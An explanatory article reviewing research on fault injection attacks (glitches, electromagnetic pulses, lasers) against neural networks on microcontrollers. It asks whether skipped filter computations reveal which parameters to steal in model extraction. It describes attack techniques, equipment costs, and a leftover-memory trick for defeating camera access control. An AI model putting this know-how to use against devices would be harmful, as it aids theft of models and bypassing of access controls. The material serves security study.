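# Fault injection and model extraction: what skipped computations reveal about a neural network's important parameters

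## Networks on chips, injected faults and model extraction

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip, for example with a dip in its supply voltage or a laser pulse, so that it makes errors. Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model, or a close copy of it, from access to its outputs or hardware. Both can be done on microcontrollers, the small, low-power computers inside sensors, medical devices and industrial machines. Many microcontrollers now run neural networks, and anyone who holds such a device can feed it inputs, read its outputs and disturb it while it runs. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) made a microcontroller skip part of a network's computation. They remarked near the end of the paper that an attacker could use the damage from a skip to identify which parameters are worth stealing.

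### Neurons and filters

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The basic working part is the neuron. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and biases, which together make up the network's parameters. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(s) = max(0, s). For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, inputs of 1.0 and 0.4 give 0.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1.0 and 0.9 give −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0. With those inputs, the chip could skip the neuron's computation and use a zero instead without affecting any later computation.

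In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input. Image networks use convolutional layers, which need fewer weights because they reuse the same ones across the image. This works because an edge looks the same in the corner as in the middle. Each filter, or kernel, in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3, that slides over the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. The sums from one filter form one channel of the layer's output. A layer with 32 filters outputs 32 channels, so a 3 × 3 filter in the next layer needs 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights to cover them all. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

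On a simple processor a convolutional layer is a set of nested loops. In slightly simplified form:

```
for k = 1 to K:                           # work on filter k begins
    for every position (x, y):
        s = bias[k]
        for every cell (m, n) of the filter, every input channel c:
            s = s + weight[k, m, n, c] * input[x+m, y+n, c]
        output[x, y, k] = ReLU(s)
    # work on filter k ends: channel k is complete
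```

Each pass through the outermost loop computes exactly one filter. A fault that makes the processor miss one pass is a single-unit skip, where a "unit" is a filter or a neuron. One channel is lost, and the rest of the network runs as usual. A fault that ends the loop early is an early loop exit, which also skips every later filter in the layer. An early exit at filter 5 therefore reveals much less about that filter than a single-unit skip would, because filters 6, 7 and so on are skipped too.

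### Eight-bit weights and where they sit

Weights usually leave training as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Microcontrollers are short of memory, and floating-point hardware costs them power and silicon, so developers quantize the network: they replace each weight by a small integer and keep one common scale for the lot. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, put the memory saving at a factor of four for signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. Gaine and colleagues used a scheme whose scale is always a power of two, so that the processor can shift bits instead of dividing:

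integer = round(weight × 2^(7−d)), where d is log₂ of the largest absolute weight, rounded up

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.9. Then d is 0, the scale is 2⁷ = 128, and a weight of 0.40 becomes 51.2, or 51 after rounding. Written out in bits:

| Value of the bit | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 51 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

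The leftmost, or most significant, bit counts for −128, so it alone decides the sign. Changing it turns 51 into −77, which takes the weight from 0.40 to −0.60. If the rightmost bit changes instead, 51 becomes 50 and the weight shifts by less than 0.01. An attacker who can learn only one bit of each weight will therefore want the leftmost one.

These chips use two kinds of memory, Flash and RAM. Flash keeps its contents without power and holds the program and the weights, which the processor reads but does not change during inference (a run of the finished network on an input). *MinUn* (2022) explains that RAM holds the intermediate results. RAM is much scarcer than Flash, and *MCUNet* (2020) gives 1 MB of Flash and 320 kB of RAM for one popular chip. An error in Flash stays until someone rewrites the memory, while an error in RAM lasts until the program next writes to that location. If the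 processor skips a computation, the location in RAM where the result belongs keeps its previous contents rather than being cleared or set to zero.

### How a disturbance becomes an error

In a processor, signals pass through logic gates between clock ticks and must settle before the next tick, when storage cells record whatever values are present. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault injection for beginners, attribute most injected faults to signals missing this deadline. A drop in supply voltage slows the signals, while an early clock tick gives them less time to settle. In both cases, a storage cell records a wrong value and the program continues with it. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip induces voltages in one region and probably disrupts the timing there, though researchers also have evidence that it disturbs the storage cells directly.

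Laser light creates a current in the silicon that can switch a single bit. Rowhammer needs no apparatus, only a program that reads the same rows of DRAM, the main memory of PCs and phones, so many times in quick succession that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and lose their bits.

These techniques differ a great deal in what they can hit and what they ask of the attacker. The price ranges below come from Liu and colleagues; most of the column on access follows Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*

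| Technique | Precision | Equipment (US dollars) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Whole chip at once; the attacker chooses only the moment | 50 to 600 | Contact with the power or clock line; on some phones and PCs, software control of the power management is enough |
| Electromagnetic pulse | One region of the chip, not a single bit | 4,000 to over 10,000 | Device in hand; the package can stay closed |
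| Laser | Down to one bit | 500 to over 50,000 | Device in hand, with the chip package open |
| Rowhammer | Bits in DRAM rows next to those the program reads | An ordinary computer | Ability to run code on the machine, possibly from afar |

These prices are only a rough guide. Researchers built the 500-dollar laser rig from cheap parts, whereas Breier and Hou estimate about 30,000 dollars for a working electromagnetic bench and 100,000 for a laser bench. Gaine and colleagues give the same two figures in euros for their own equipment.

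Success rates vary just as widely. Liu and colleagues list 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100% for lasers, each from a single experiment on a different target. They also warn against reading too much into such rates. A method that works once in a hundred attempts and makes ten attempts a minute needs ten minutes per success, while one that works once in a thousand but makes a thousand attempts a minute needs only one minute. For extraction, this time per success probably matters more than the price of the bench, because the attacker may need thousands of faulted inferences (runs of the network during which a fault occurs).

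Rowhammer acts on DRAM, so it mostly doesn't work against neural networks on microcontrollers. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* that these chips keep their weights in Flash.

### Fault models

A fault model describes the result of a fault, which affects what an attacker can do more than the underlying physics does. Most of the literature on extraction uses four fault models.

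After an instruction skip, the processor behaves as if one instruction were missing from the program. If the skipped instruction is the one that jumps back to the start of a loop, the loop ends. Very different disturbances can cause a skip. According to Gaine and colleagues, an electromagnetic pulse delays signals so that an instruction changes or drops out, whereas a laser can alter bits in the instruction's own code, turning it into one that does nothing.

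The other three concern data. A bit-flip changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. A bit-set makes a bit 1 whatever its previous value (a bit-reset makes it 0). A stuck-at-zero fault holds a value at 0 whatever the program tries to store there. If that value is a neuron's output, the neuron has no effect on the rest of the network.

A bit-flip on the most significant bit of a weight always changes the weight, but a bit-set changes it only if that bit is 0. A bit-set turns 51 into −77 but leaves −51 unchanged, because the most significant bit of a negative number is already 1. An attacker can therefore learn a weight's sign from whether the fault causes an error, which is the idea behind the safe-error attack.

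All of these are idealisations, because a real pulse can miss, crash the device or corrupt something other than the intended instruction. Gaine and colleagues report that their target often froze or restarted while they searched for a spot where electromagnetic pulses worked, and that this happened less often with the laser.

Fault attacks began in cryptography in 1997 and targeted secret keys. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* that a single erroneous signature can break some implementations of the RSA scheme. The same year, Biham and Shamir described a fault attack that works on most ciphers in which sender and receiver share one key.

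Researchers have mostly injected faults into neural networks to cause misclassification, not to extract the model. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) tabulates physical fault attacks on embedded networks. Of the 17 entries before its own, 15 are attempts to make the network misclassify and two are attempts to extract the model. Much of the evidence on skipped computations therefore comes from researchers who wanted to cause wrong predictions, and who measured the drop in accuracy rather than what an attacker could learn from it.

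### What counts as a copy

The model under attack is called the victim model, and the attacker's copy is called the substitute model. The attacker's goal determines how good the copy has to be. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the possible goals by difficulty in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

The easiest goal is task accuracy, where the substitute should give the correct label as often as possible and may well be more accurate than the victim. This suits a thief who wants a working product without paying for the training.

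Fidelity is the copy's agreement with the victim, including on the victim's mistakes. It is usually measured as the share of inputs to which both models give the same label. If the victim labels a certain boot as a sneaker, a faithful copy must do the same. An attacker wants fidelity when using the copy to prepare other attacks, such as inputs that fool the victim, because attacks developed on a faithful copy are more likely to work on the victim.

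Functional equivalence is the hardest goal, because the substitute model Ô must give the same output as the victim model O on every possible input x, or Ô(x) = O(x).

Recovering identical weights would be a stronger goal still, but an attacker cannot do this from outputs alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *SNIFF* (2020), a fault attack on a network's last layer, notes that this impossibility holds for the fault-free case. A fault acts on a particular place in the hardware, so an attacker can use it to distinguish two networks whose normal outputs agree.

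Extraction can also work well without faults. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but not the labels. With 4,000 queries to the victim and no faults, the substitute reached 93.3% accuracy, against 95.75% for the victim, and 94.0% fidelity. However, the method needs a lot of data, and its fidelity is limited. In a separate test with pictures of clothing, substitutes trained on the victim's own training set agreed with it on only about 93.4% of test images, because randomness in training gives each run somewhat different weights. Attacks that solve for the weights mathematically avoid that limit but need many more queries. Hector and colleagues cite one that recovered the 100,000 parameters of a two-layer network almost perfectly with about three million (2^21.5) queries.

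### What the attacker knows and sees

An attacker may know the model's architecture (the number and type of layers and the number of filters in each), or have part of the training data or similar data from elsewhere. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call an attacker with minimal information about the model "black-box" and one with partial knowledge "grey-box". Hector and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture but none of the weights, has less than 10% of the training data, and can query the device without limit.

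The network's answers also vary in how much information they contain. The least informative answer in Jagielski and colleagues' list is the winning label alone. More informative answers add that label's score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, or the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the network computes its scores.

This matters for studying skips. If skipping a filter lowers the score for "boot" from 0.90 to 0.60 and "boot" still wins, an attacker who sees only labels won't notice the change and may conclude that the filter is useless. An attacker who sees scores would notice this drop but could miss a smaller one. In the 8-bit set-up of Hector and colleagues, scores are whole numbers from 0 to 127, so a small enough effect disappears in the rounding.

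Gaine and colleagues' suggestion is appealing because recovering weights from hardware is slow, often one bit at a time, while a skip removes a whole filter in a single run and does not always require a laser. If the network's output depended mostly on a few filters, an attacker could find them by skipping, recover their weights, and leave the others to ordinary training. But a skip shows only how the output changed on the inputs the attacker tried, with whatever value replaced the missing result. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker can use the damage from skipping a computation to decide which parameters are worth recovering.

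## Skipping filters in a small image classifier

The network that Gaine and colleagues attacked sorts greyscale pictures of clothing into ten classes, such as T-shirts, sneakers and bags. The pictures come from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The network starts with two convolutional layers, with 32 and 48 filters. After each one, a pooling step halves the width and height of every channel by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Two fully connected layers follow, the first with 24 neurons and the second with 10, one for each class. The researchers skipped filters in the first convolutional layer, which has only 320 of the network's 70,914 parameters.

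The network labels 91% of the test images correctly in its original floating-point form. The researchers converted it to 8-bit integers with NNoM, an open-source library, and ran it on a microcontroller with a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit processor core. On the chip, accuracy ranged from 77% to 88% over random sets of 100 images. Some of the loss may come from overflows in the library's integer arithmetic. For the fault experiments, they used the set with the lowest accuracy, 77%. They report that other sets gave similar results, and that fixing the overflow did not change this. With 100 images per set, a difference of two or three percentage points between two faults is a difference of two or three images.

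The researchers also had advantages that a thief would probably lack. They could read the program's source code, and they added instructions to it that signalled when to inject the fault.

### How one missing branch ends a layer

At the end of each pass through the loop over the 32 filters, the program adds one to a counter and compares it with the number of filters. If any filters are left, a branch instruction sends the processor back to the start of the loop. Without that branch, the processor would continue to the next instruction in memory, which is after the loop.

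If a fault removes the branch after filter 5, filters 6 to 32 never run. Each of those 27 filters needs 28 × 28 × 9 = 7,056 multiplications, so one missing instruction cancels about 190,000 multiplications. The program gives no error message, and the network still outputs a label.

Gaine and colleagues first simulated this early loop exit at successive filters, on five sets of 100 images. Accuracy was lower for earlier exits, but the decline was very uneven. They report accuracies of 75% to 82% for exits from the 17th filter onwards, although an exit at the 17th skips 15 of the 32 filters. An exit at the first filter reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

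The researchers attribute the flat part of the curve to most networks having more filters than they need. Developers often prune such networks, removing a large share of the filters with little loss of accuracy. The researchers also hypothesize that the first filters capture most of the useful features, but an early exit always removes the last filters as a group, so it cannot confirm or rule this out.

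On the real chip, electromagnetic pulses gave almost the same curve for the one set of images the researchers tested. Some pulses had no effect, so the network ran normally and the measured accuracy came out a few points too high. The pulses crashed the board at filters 14 and 19, causing two sharp drops in the curve. An attacker who counted a crash as a wrong answer would mistake these drops, which come from the injection, for evidence that the two filters matter a great deal.

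The laser contributed only one point to the curve because the researchers found it very hard to time the pulse correctly for different filters. They tried only the first filter and got the expected 10%. The evidence for the flat part of the curve, which the extraction idea depends on, therefore comes from simulation and electromagnetic pulses.

### Leftovers from the previous picture

When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the network's answers matched those of the last run without a fault. Gaine and colleagues call this the memory effect, and it occurs because the program does not clear the convolutional layer's output from RAM between pictures. After an exit at the first filter, 31 of the 32 channels still contain what the chip computed for the earlier picture. The later layers process these old channels, so if the earlier picture showed a boot, the answer is "boot" again.

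The attack's intended target is access control. An unauthorised person could step in front of a camera just after an authorised one, inject the fault and receive the authorised person's result. The next normal run overwrites the leftover data, so the attack leaves no trace on the chip, although the faulted inference finishes sooner than usual.

Because of the memory effect, the 10% accuracy may well come from the network correctly classifying an earlier picture rather than guessing. With ten equally common classes, an earlier picture's label matches the current one about one time in ten, the same rate as random guessing.

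Later exits presumably leave a mixture of the two pictures. If the loop ends at the 17th filter, 17 channels describe the current picture and the other 15 still describe an earlier one. The accuracy of 75% to 82% then measures the network's performance on this mixture, which may differ from its performance with 15 channels of zeros.

An attacker who chooses the inputs also controls which values are left in memory from the previous run, and a poor choice can hide a filter's importance. Suppose the attacker runs the same picture twice and injects the fault only in the second run. If nothing has overwritten the memory in between, the old channels are identical to the ones the skipped computation would have produced. The output then does not change, and even the most important filter looks useless.

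### Leaving out one filter

To compare filters, an attacker needs to skip one at a time, which Gaine and colleagues simulated in a modified version of the program. Accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on the filter. They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a fifth of the original accuracy. The largest drop would be from 77% to 57% in the first case and to about 62% in the second.

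They add that the same thing could happen in the unmodified library if a fault made the processor repeat an instruction. Each pass through the loop adds one to the counter, so if the processor repeats that addition, the counter increases by two and the program skips one filter. They only simulated this fault, which would be the most useful one for ranking filters, and did not try it on the chip with either the laser or electromagnetic pulses.

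Together, the simulation and the early exits still show that filters in this layer differ in how much accuracy depends on them, at least for these 100 pictures. Removing the last 15 filters together lowers accuracy only slightly, while removing one particular filter can lower it by up to 20%. The researchers compare this result with attacks that flip a few carefully chosen weight bits, which usually work by disabling a filter that was already important. However, they report only the largest drop. The drops for all 32 filters would have shown whether a few filters stand out or whether importance declines gradually.

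A different library can greatly change the effect of a skipped instruction. NNoM can run its convolutions with CMSIS-NN, a library from the chip designer ARM that rearranges the picture and the filters into two large tables and multiplies them. In a first simulation of this version, skipping one instruction in the loop over the filters made the network label 98 of the 100 pictures as T-shirts. Such a fault reveals very little about any filter, because accuracy is at chance level whatever the filters contain.

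### Faults in single neurons

Gaine and colleagues also attacked the layer with 24 neurons, where they disturbed either a neuron's bias or its activation function.

In the first case, the fault skips the instruction that stores the bias. In the simulation, this left a memory address in place of the bias, and the address was so much larger that it outweighed the rest of the neuron's sum. The neuron still runs, but its output is wrong on every picture, which pushes the network towards particular classes. With a fault in the first neuron's bias, the network labelled about half of the 100 pictures as T-shirts.

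The activation function in this layer is ReLU, which the program carries out by checking whether a sum is negative and, if so, replacing it with zero. A skip can either force the replacement, so that the output is always zero, or prevent it, so that negative sums pass through unchanged. For example, a neuron with sums of 0.3 and −0.2 on two pictures normally outputs 0.3 and 0. It outputs 0 and 0 if the replacement is forced, and 0.3 and −0.2 if it is prevented.

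Only the forced zero amounts to skipping the neuron, because the next layer then receives nothing from it. In simulation it caused fewer wrong labels than preventing the overwriting did, so the researchers chose the more damaging fault for their tests on the chip. The accuracies were as follows:

| Fault | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77% | 77% | 77% |
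| Bias of the first neuron | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Bias of the second neuron | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Bias of the third neuron | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Bias of the fourth neuron | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| ReLU without the overwriting | 74% | about 74% | 61% |

The other 20 biases gave comparable results. In the simulation, corrupting a bias lowers accuracy by between 37 and 51 points, while letting negative sums through lowers it by about three. Forcing a zero presumably lowers it even less. A neuron in this layer can look essential or almost unnecessary, depending on what the fault puts in place of the correct value. An attacker who sees accuracy collapse and assumes the fault simply removed the neuron would greatly overestimate its importance.

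Breier, Hou and colleagues had produced the forced zero with a laser five years earlier in *DeepLaser* (2018), using toy networks on an 8-bit microcontroller. When a sum was positive, their program stored it and then jumped past the instructions that write a zero. When the laser made the chip skip the jump, the program immediately overwrote the sum with zero.

They also attacked the sigmoid, an older activation function that turns a sum s into a number between 0 and 1:

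sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here the laser made the processor skip the step that computes the minus sign. This changed the output from y to 1 − y, so a neuron that should have produced 0.9 produced 0.1. The same fault in a third function, the hyperbolic tangent, reversed the sign of the output. Both faults leave the neuron active but make its output misleading, which should do more damage than an output of zero.

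A simulation on larger networks for recognising handwritten digits supports this. Breier and his co-authors injected faults into randomly chosen neurons of the last hidden layer, which had between 15 and 80 neurons. To change the label more than half of the time, an attacker had to disturb at least half of the neurons when their activation function was sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and force at least three quarters of them to zero when it was ReLU.

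These figures suggest that an attacker would struggle to cause wrong labels by skipping neurons, or to rank the neurons that way. If the label usually stays the same when half the ReLU neurons in a layer are skipped, it will seldom change when only one is. An attacker who sees only labels would then need a great many faulted inferences to tell one neuron from another. But the neurons were chosen at random, so a few could matter much more than the rest without this showing in the averages.

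Later work has used the forced zero for other purposes. *DeepBaR* (2024) uses it to plant backdoors, hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger later.

### Whether real faults are clean skips

A researcher can easily simulate a skip by leaving out an instruction, but a physical fault may do something else. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) treats the skip as a special case of instruction replacement, in which the new instruction changes nothing that the program uses. Other replacements can cause errors beyond those caused by losing the original instruction.

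Gaine and colleagues' experiments only partly matched their simulation. The early loop exits mostly matched it, apart from the misses and crashes. For ReLU, the laser results agreed with the simulation, but electromagnetic pulses lowered accuracy to 61% instead of 74%. The researchers found some zeros among the outputs and concluded that a few pulses had forced a zero rather than prevented one. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because forced zeros did less harm than the intended fault in the simulation.

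Hommes and colleagues examined a register, a small storage location inside the processor, on another Cortex-M4. They sent an electromagnetic pulse while the processor was loading a pixel with the value 73. The register still held 54, the value of the previous pixel, so a skipped load would have left 54 there. They found 0 instead, which means the pulse had corrupted the data without skipping the instruction. In a separate experiment on a convolution, however, simulating the skip of one multiplication instruction reproduced the wrong value they had seen on the chip.

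Clock glitches can be just as ambiguous. In *CRAFT*, Malik, Mihir and Aysu (2025) simulated 9,248 glitches on a processor running a digit-recognition network and picked out 248 that skipped an instruction, corrupted its result or sent the program to a wrong address. Slightly different glitches caused the same load instruction to be skipped, to load a zero or to load a partly wrong number. When they repeated the four main cases on real hardware, three matched the simulation. In the fourth, the register held a nonzero number instead of the simulated zero.

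One glitch can also affect several instructions. In *Future Result Capture*, Boulifa, Chehab and colleagues (2026) injected clock and voltage glitches into a commercial microcontroller while it ran short sequences of arithmetic. The target instruction sometimes stored the result of the instruction after it. In a longer sequence, the next instruction was skipped and the third ran correctly. Of the following four, two were skipped and two gave wrong results. This pattern was reproducible, so an attacker could not average it out by repeating the injection.

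The most direct comparison on a neural network comes from a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the robustness of neural networks in the presence of fault injection* (Alkema, 2024). Alkema injected clock glitches into a small digit-recognition network on a Cortex-M4 and tried to reproduce the wrong outputs by skipping instructions in a debugger, but none of the attempts matched. After glitches, values inside the network showed flipped signs, infinities, errors by powers of two and whole layers of zeros. One glitch raised the score for the digit 5 from 3.18 to 131,075.19 and left the other nine scores unchanged. The difference is almost exactly 2¹⁷, as if a single wrong power of two had been added to the sum.

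Alkema's result is evidence against clean skips, but it does not rule them out. The debugger could not run during a glitch, and Alkema could not establish which instruction each glitch had hit, so some glitches may have been ordinary skips in code that the debugger session did not cover. But an attacker with a stranger's device would have even less information about what each glitch hit. Most of the successful glitches also changed the scores but not the winning label.

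Unclean faults are a more serious problem for ranking filters than for causing mistakes. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can use any fault that produces one, but measuring a filter's importance requires knowing that the fault removed that filter and changed nothing else. The early loop exit probably comes closest to this on a real chip, since its measured curve agrees with the simulation, but it removes a whole group of filters. No comparable physical evidence exists for the single-filter skip in this network.

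### The suggestion about extraction

Gaine and colleagues address model extraction in one paragraph of their discussion. Most of their work concerns how faults damage predictions, but they note that other researchers had recently used faults to leak information about a model's parameters. For future work, they propose studying what one or several instruction skips can reveal about those parameters.

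They then conclude that skipping filters provides important information about how much those filters matter for the prediction. The early-exit curve shows that ending the loop at the 17th filter has little effect on accuracy, so they infer that most of the important filters are among the first. An attacker may therefore "put his effort only on recovering a small part of the parameters", which could make the attack significantly easier.

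The researchers did not recover any weights, train a substitute model, or estimate how much work an attacker would save. It is also a little odd that they base the inference on the early exits. Their single-filter simulation compares individual filters, which an attacker choosing between filters would need to do, but they do not mention it in the paragraph where they make the inference.

No later paper or thesis appears to have tested the suggestion. A paper by Hector and colleagues shares two authors with that of Gaine's group and went online on the same day in August 2023. Its extraction method recovers bits of the weights with safe-error attacks instead of skipping filters. The 2026 table by Hommes and colleagues still lists the filter experiment under misclassification. The table's two extraction attacks are the one by Hector's group and a more recent one that uses electromagnetic pulses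 on a network's output layer.

A master's thesis, also from Leiden, comes somewhat closer. In *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, Ren (2024) simulated faults that force single bits of a weight to zero in small, fully connected networks, and used the change in accuracy after each fault to work out the original bit. One of the thesis's supervisors, Mathieu Dumont, is also an author of the safe-error paper. Like Gaine's group, Ren uses drops in accuracy to learn about the parameters, but the aim is to recover the weights bit by bit, not to decide which ones an attacker could ignore.

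## What the effect of a skip says about importance

One way to measure a unit's importance is to remove it and record how much worse the network performs. Training judges performance by the loss, a number that rises as the network gives lower scores to the correct classes. For a set of inputs D, the importance of unit i is

importance(i) = (loss on D with unit i's output replaced by r) − (loss on D with the network intact)

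The value r is what the later layers receive in place of the unit's output, usually zero. The formula also works with accuracy, or with agreement (the share of inputs that keep their original label), if the subtraction is reversed. Importance depends on D and r, so two experimenters who use different pictures or replacement values can rank the same filters differently and both be right.

Researchers who prune networks use the same measure, often under the name leave-one-out. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, trained the image network VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of birds and then removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn. The resulting ranking was their reference, or "oracle", for judging faster methods. Ranking the channels within a layer by the size of their filters' weights gave a rank correlation of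 only 0.27 with the oracle, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose to 0.73 when they instead multiplied each channel's output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output, which estimates the effect of setting the output to zero.

Both shortcuts need the weights, which an extraction attacker does not have. A clean single-unit skip needs only the device and would give the attacker the measurement that the shortcuts approximate. This supports the suggestion by Gaine and colleagues.

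Removing a channel sometimes lowers the loss. Molchanov and colleagues therefore compared ranking channels by the signed change in loss with ranking them by the absolute change, and found that pruning by absolute change preserved accuracy better. An attacker who wants fidelity should probably ignore the sign too, because the copy also has to reproduce the effects of filters that cause the victim model's mistakes.

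### Early exits and the order of the filters

An early loop exit removes a group of filters, so it measures something different from leave-one-out importance, which is the accuracy a filter adds when all the others have run. If A(j) is the accuracy when the loop ends after filter j, then A(j) − A(j − 1) is the accuracy filter j adds when every earlier filter has run and no later one has.

The two can differ widely when filters overlap. Take an invented layer with three filters, where A and B detect the same edge and C detects something else:

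| Filters that run | None | A, B or both | C alone | C with A, B or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 50% | 30% | 80% |

If the program runs the filters in the order C, A, B, the result is 30% when it exits after the first filter and 80% when it exits after the second or third, so the last filter, B, looks unnecessary. In the order A, B, C, the result is 50% after the first or second filter and 80% after the third, so the last filter, C, looks essential.

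A layer's filters have no natural order. Suppose an engineer swaps filters 3 and 20, with their biases, and swaps the weights the next layer applies to channels 3 and 20. Every sum in the next layer then has the same terms in a different order, and pooling handles each channel separately, so the network's outputs stay the same. Each filter keeps its leave-one-out importance in its new position, but the early-exit curve can change.

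Gaine and colleagues infer from the flat part of their curve that the most important filters come first, without discussing reordering. The objection is an argument from the network's equations, and nobody appears to have tested it on their network. There is little reason to expect training to put important filters first. Training normally starts all the filters in a layer from random weights drawn in the same way and updates them by the same rule, so every position is equally likely to hold the most important filter unless the network's designers sorted the filters.

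A curve can also flatten when no filter matters more than any other. If a network has 32 filters of four kinds, eight of each, and needs only one of each kind, all 32 are equally important. In 99.8% of the possible orders, the first 17 filters include all four kinds, so the curve is flat by the 17th filter.

The order of the layers does matter, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Molchanov and colleagues found that the median importance of a channel tended to fall with depth, though every layer had some channels near the top of the ranking and some near the bottom. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) also found, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from late ones. Neither result concerns the order of filters within a layer.

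A simple control would settle the question for a particular network. The experimenter shuffles the filters, rearranges the next layer's weights to match, and checks that the fault-free outputs have not changed, then simulates the early exits again. This is repeated for a few hundred random orders. If the original curve flattens sooner than nearly all the shuffled ones, the first filters in that network matter more, but if it lies among them, the filters' position has no significance. Morcos and colleagues took a similar precaution by averaging their removal curves over 10 random orders.

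If the shuffled curves all flatten at about the same point, an attacker learns roughly how many filters the network needs but not which ones. Stealing almost any 17 filters, including the first 17, would then be a reasonable plan.

### Filters that duplicate each other

Skipping one unit at a time avoids the problem of order, but it can badly underestimate the importance of duplicates. In the three-filter example, skipping either A or B alone doesn't change accuracy because the other still runs, while skipping C lowers accuracy by 30 points. An attacker who recovered only the filters with a visible effect would take C and end up with 30% accuracy, although skipping A and B together lowers accuracy by 50 points.

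Morcos and colleagues describe how this can arise through dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network does not rely on any one of them. A network with spare capacity can store the same information in several units, so that it still works if it loses any one copy but fails if it loses all of them.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, shares out the credit among duplicates. If v(S) is the accuracy when only the filters in the set S run, the Shapley value of filter i is

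φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(filters before i, and i itself) − v(filters before i)]

For the three filters there are six orders:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Average | 21.7 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The three averages add up to 70 points, the full gain from 10% to 80%. A and B now get almost as much credit as C.

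Shapley values are very hard to measure with faults. A layer with 32 filters has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets of filters. Sampling 1,000 random orders of the filters instead still takes about 31,000 sets, or 3.1 million faulted inferences at 100 pictures per set. The average set leaves out 16 filters, which generally means 16 separate skips in one run. If each skip works 90% of the time, all 16 work in only 19% of runs.

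Measuring only single filters and pairs is a cheaper compromise. Ye and Zhang (2026), in *PruneShift*, define the interaction of two units as

q(i, j) = L(i, j removed) − L(i removed) − L(j removed) + L(intact)

where L is the loss, and add half of each interaction to the leave-one-out importance of both units. If units interact only in pairs, the result equals the Shapley value. With drops in accuracy in place of losses, the three filters get 25, 25 and 30, which is close to the exact values. A layer with 32 filters needs 528 measurements, none of which involves more than two skips.

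Even with exact Shapley values, an attacker cannot tell which filters to take together. Suppose C added only 10 points in every order. A and B would score 20 each and C would score 10, so the duplicates A and B would rank highest. Recovering both would give 50% accuracy, while recovering A and C would give 60%. Molchanov and colleagues deal with such dependence by removing one channel at a time and measuring the others again. Once A is gone, the importance of B rises from 0 to 40. To do the same with faults, an attacker would have to keep skipping A while testing every other filter.

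Ye and Zhang prove more generally that a score can order candidate sets almost perfectly, yet the set it ranks first can still be poor. If the score swaps the best two of 100 candidates, the rank correlation is still 0.99999, no matter how much worse the second-best set is.

Overlap between channels is common in trained networks. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from image networks of three designs. When a removal did noticeable damage, they tried rebuilding the missing channel from eight others in the same layer. This helped in 84% of cases and undid a median of 69% of the damage.

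A skip measures the damage before the rest of the network can adjust, but an attacker extracting a model intends to train whatever is missing from the copy. Molchanov and colleagues pruned about half the channels from a version of VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The share of photographs with the right label among the network's top five guesses fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, then rose to 84.5% after a little more training. Skipping a filter can therefore do a lot of damage even when the filter is easy to relearn.

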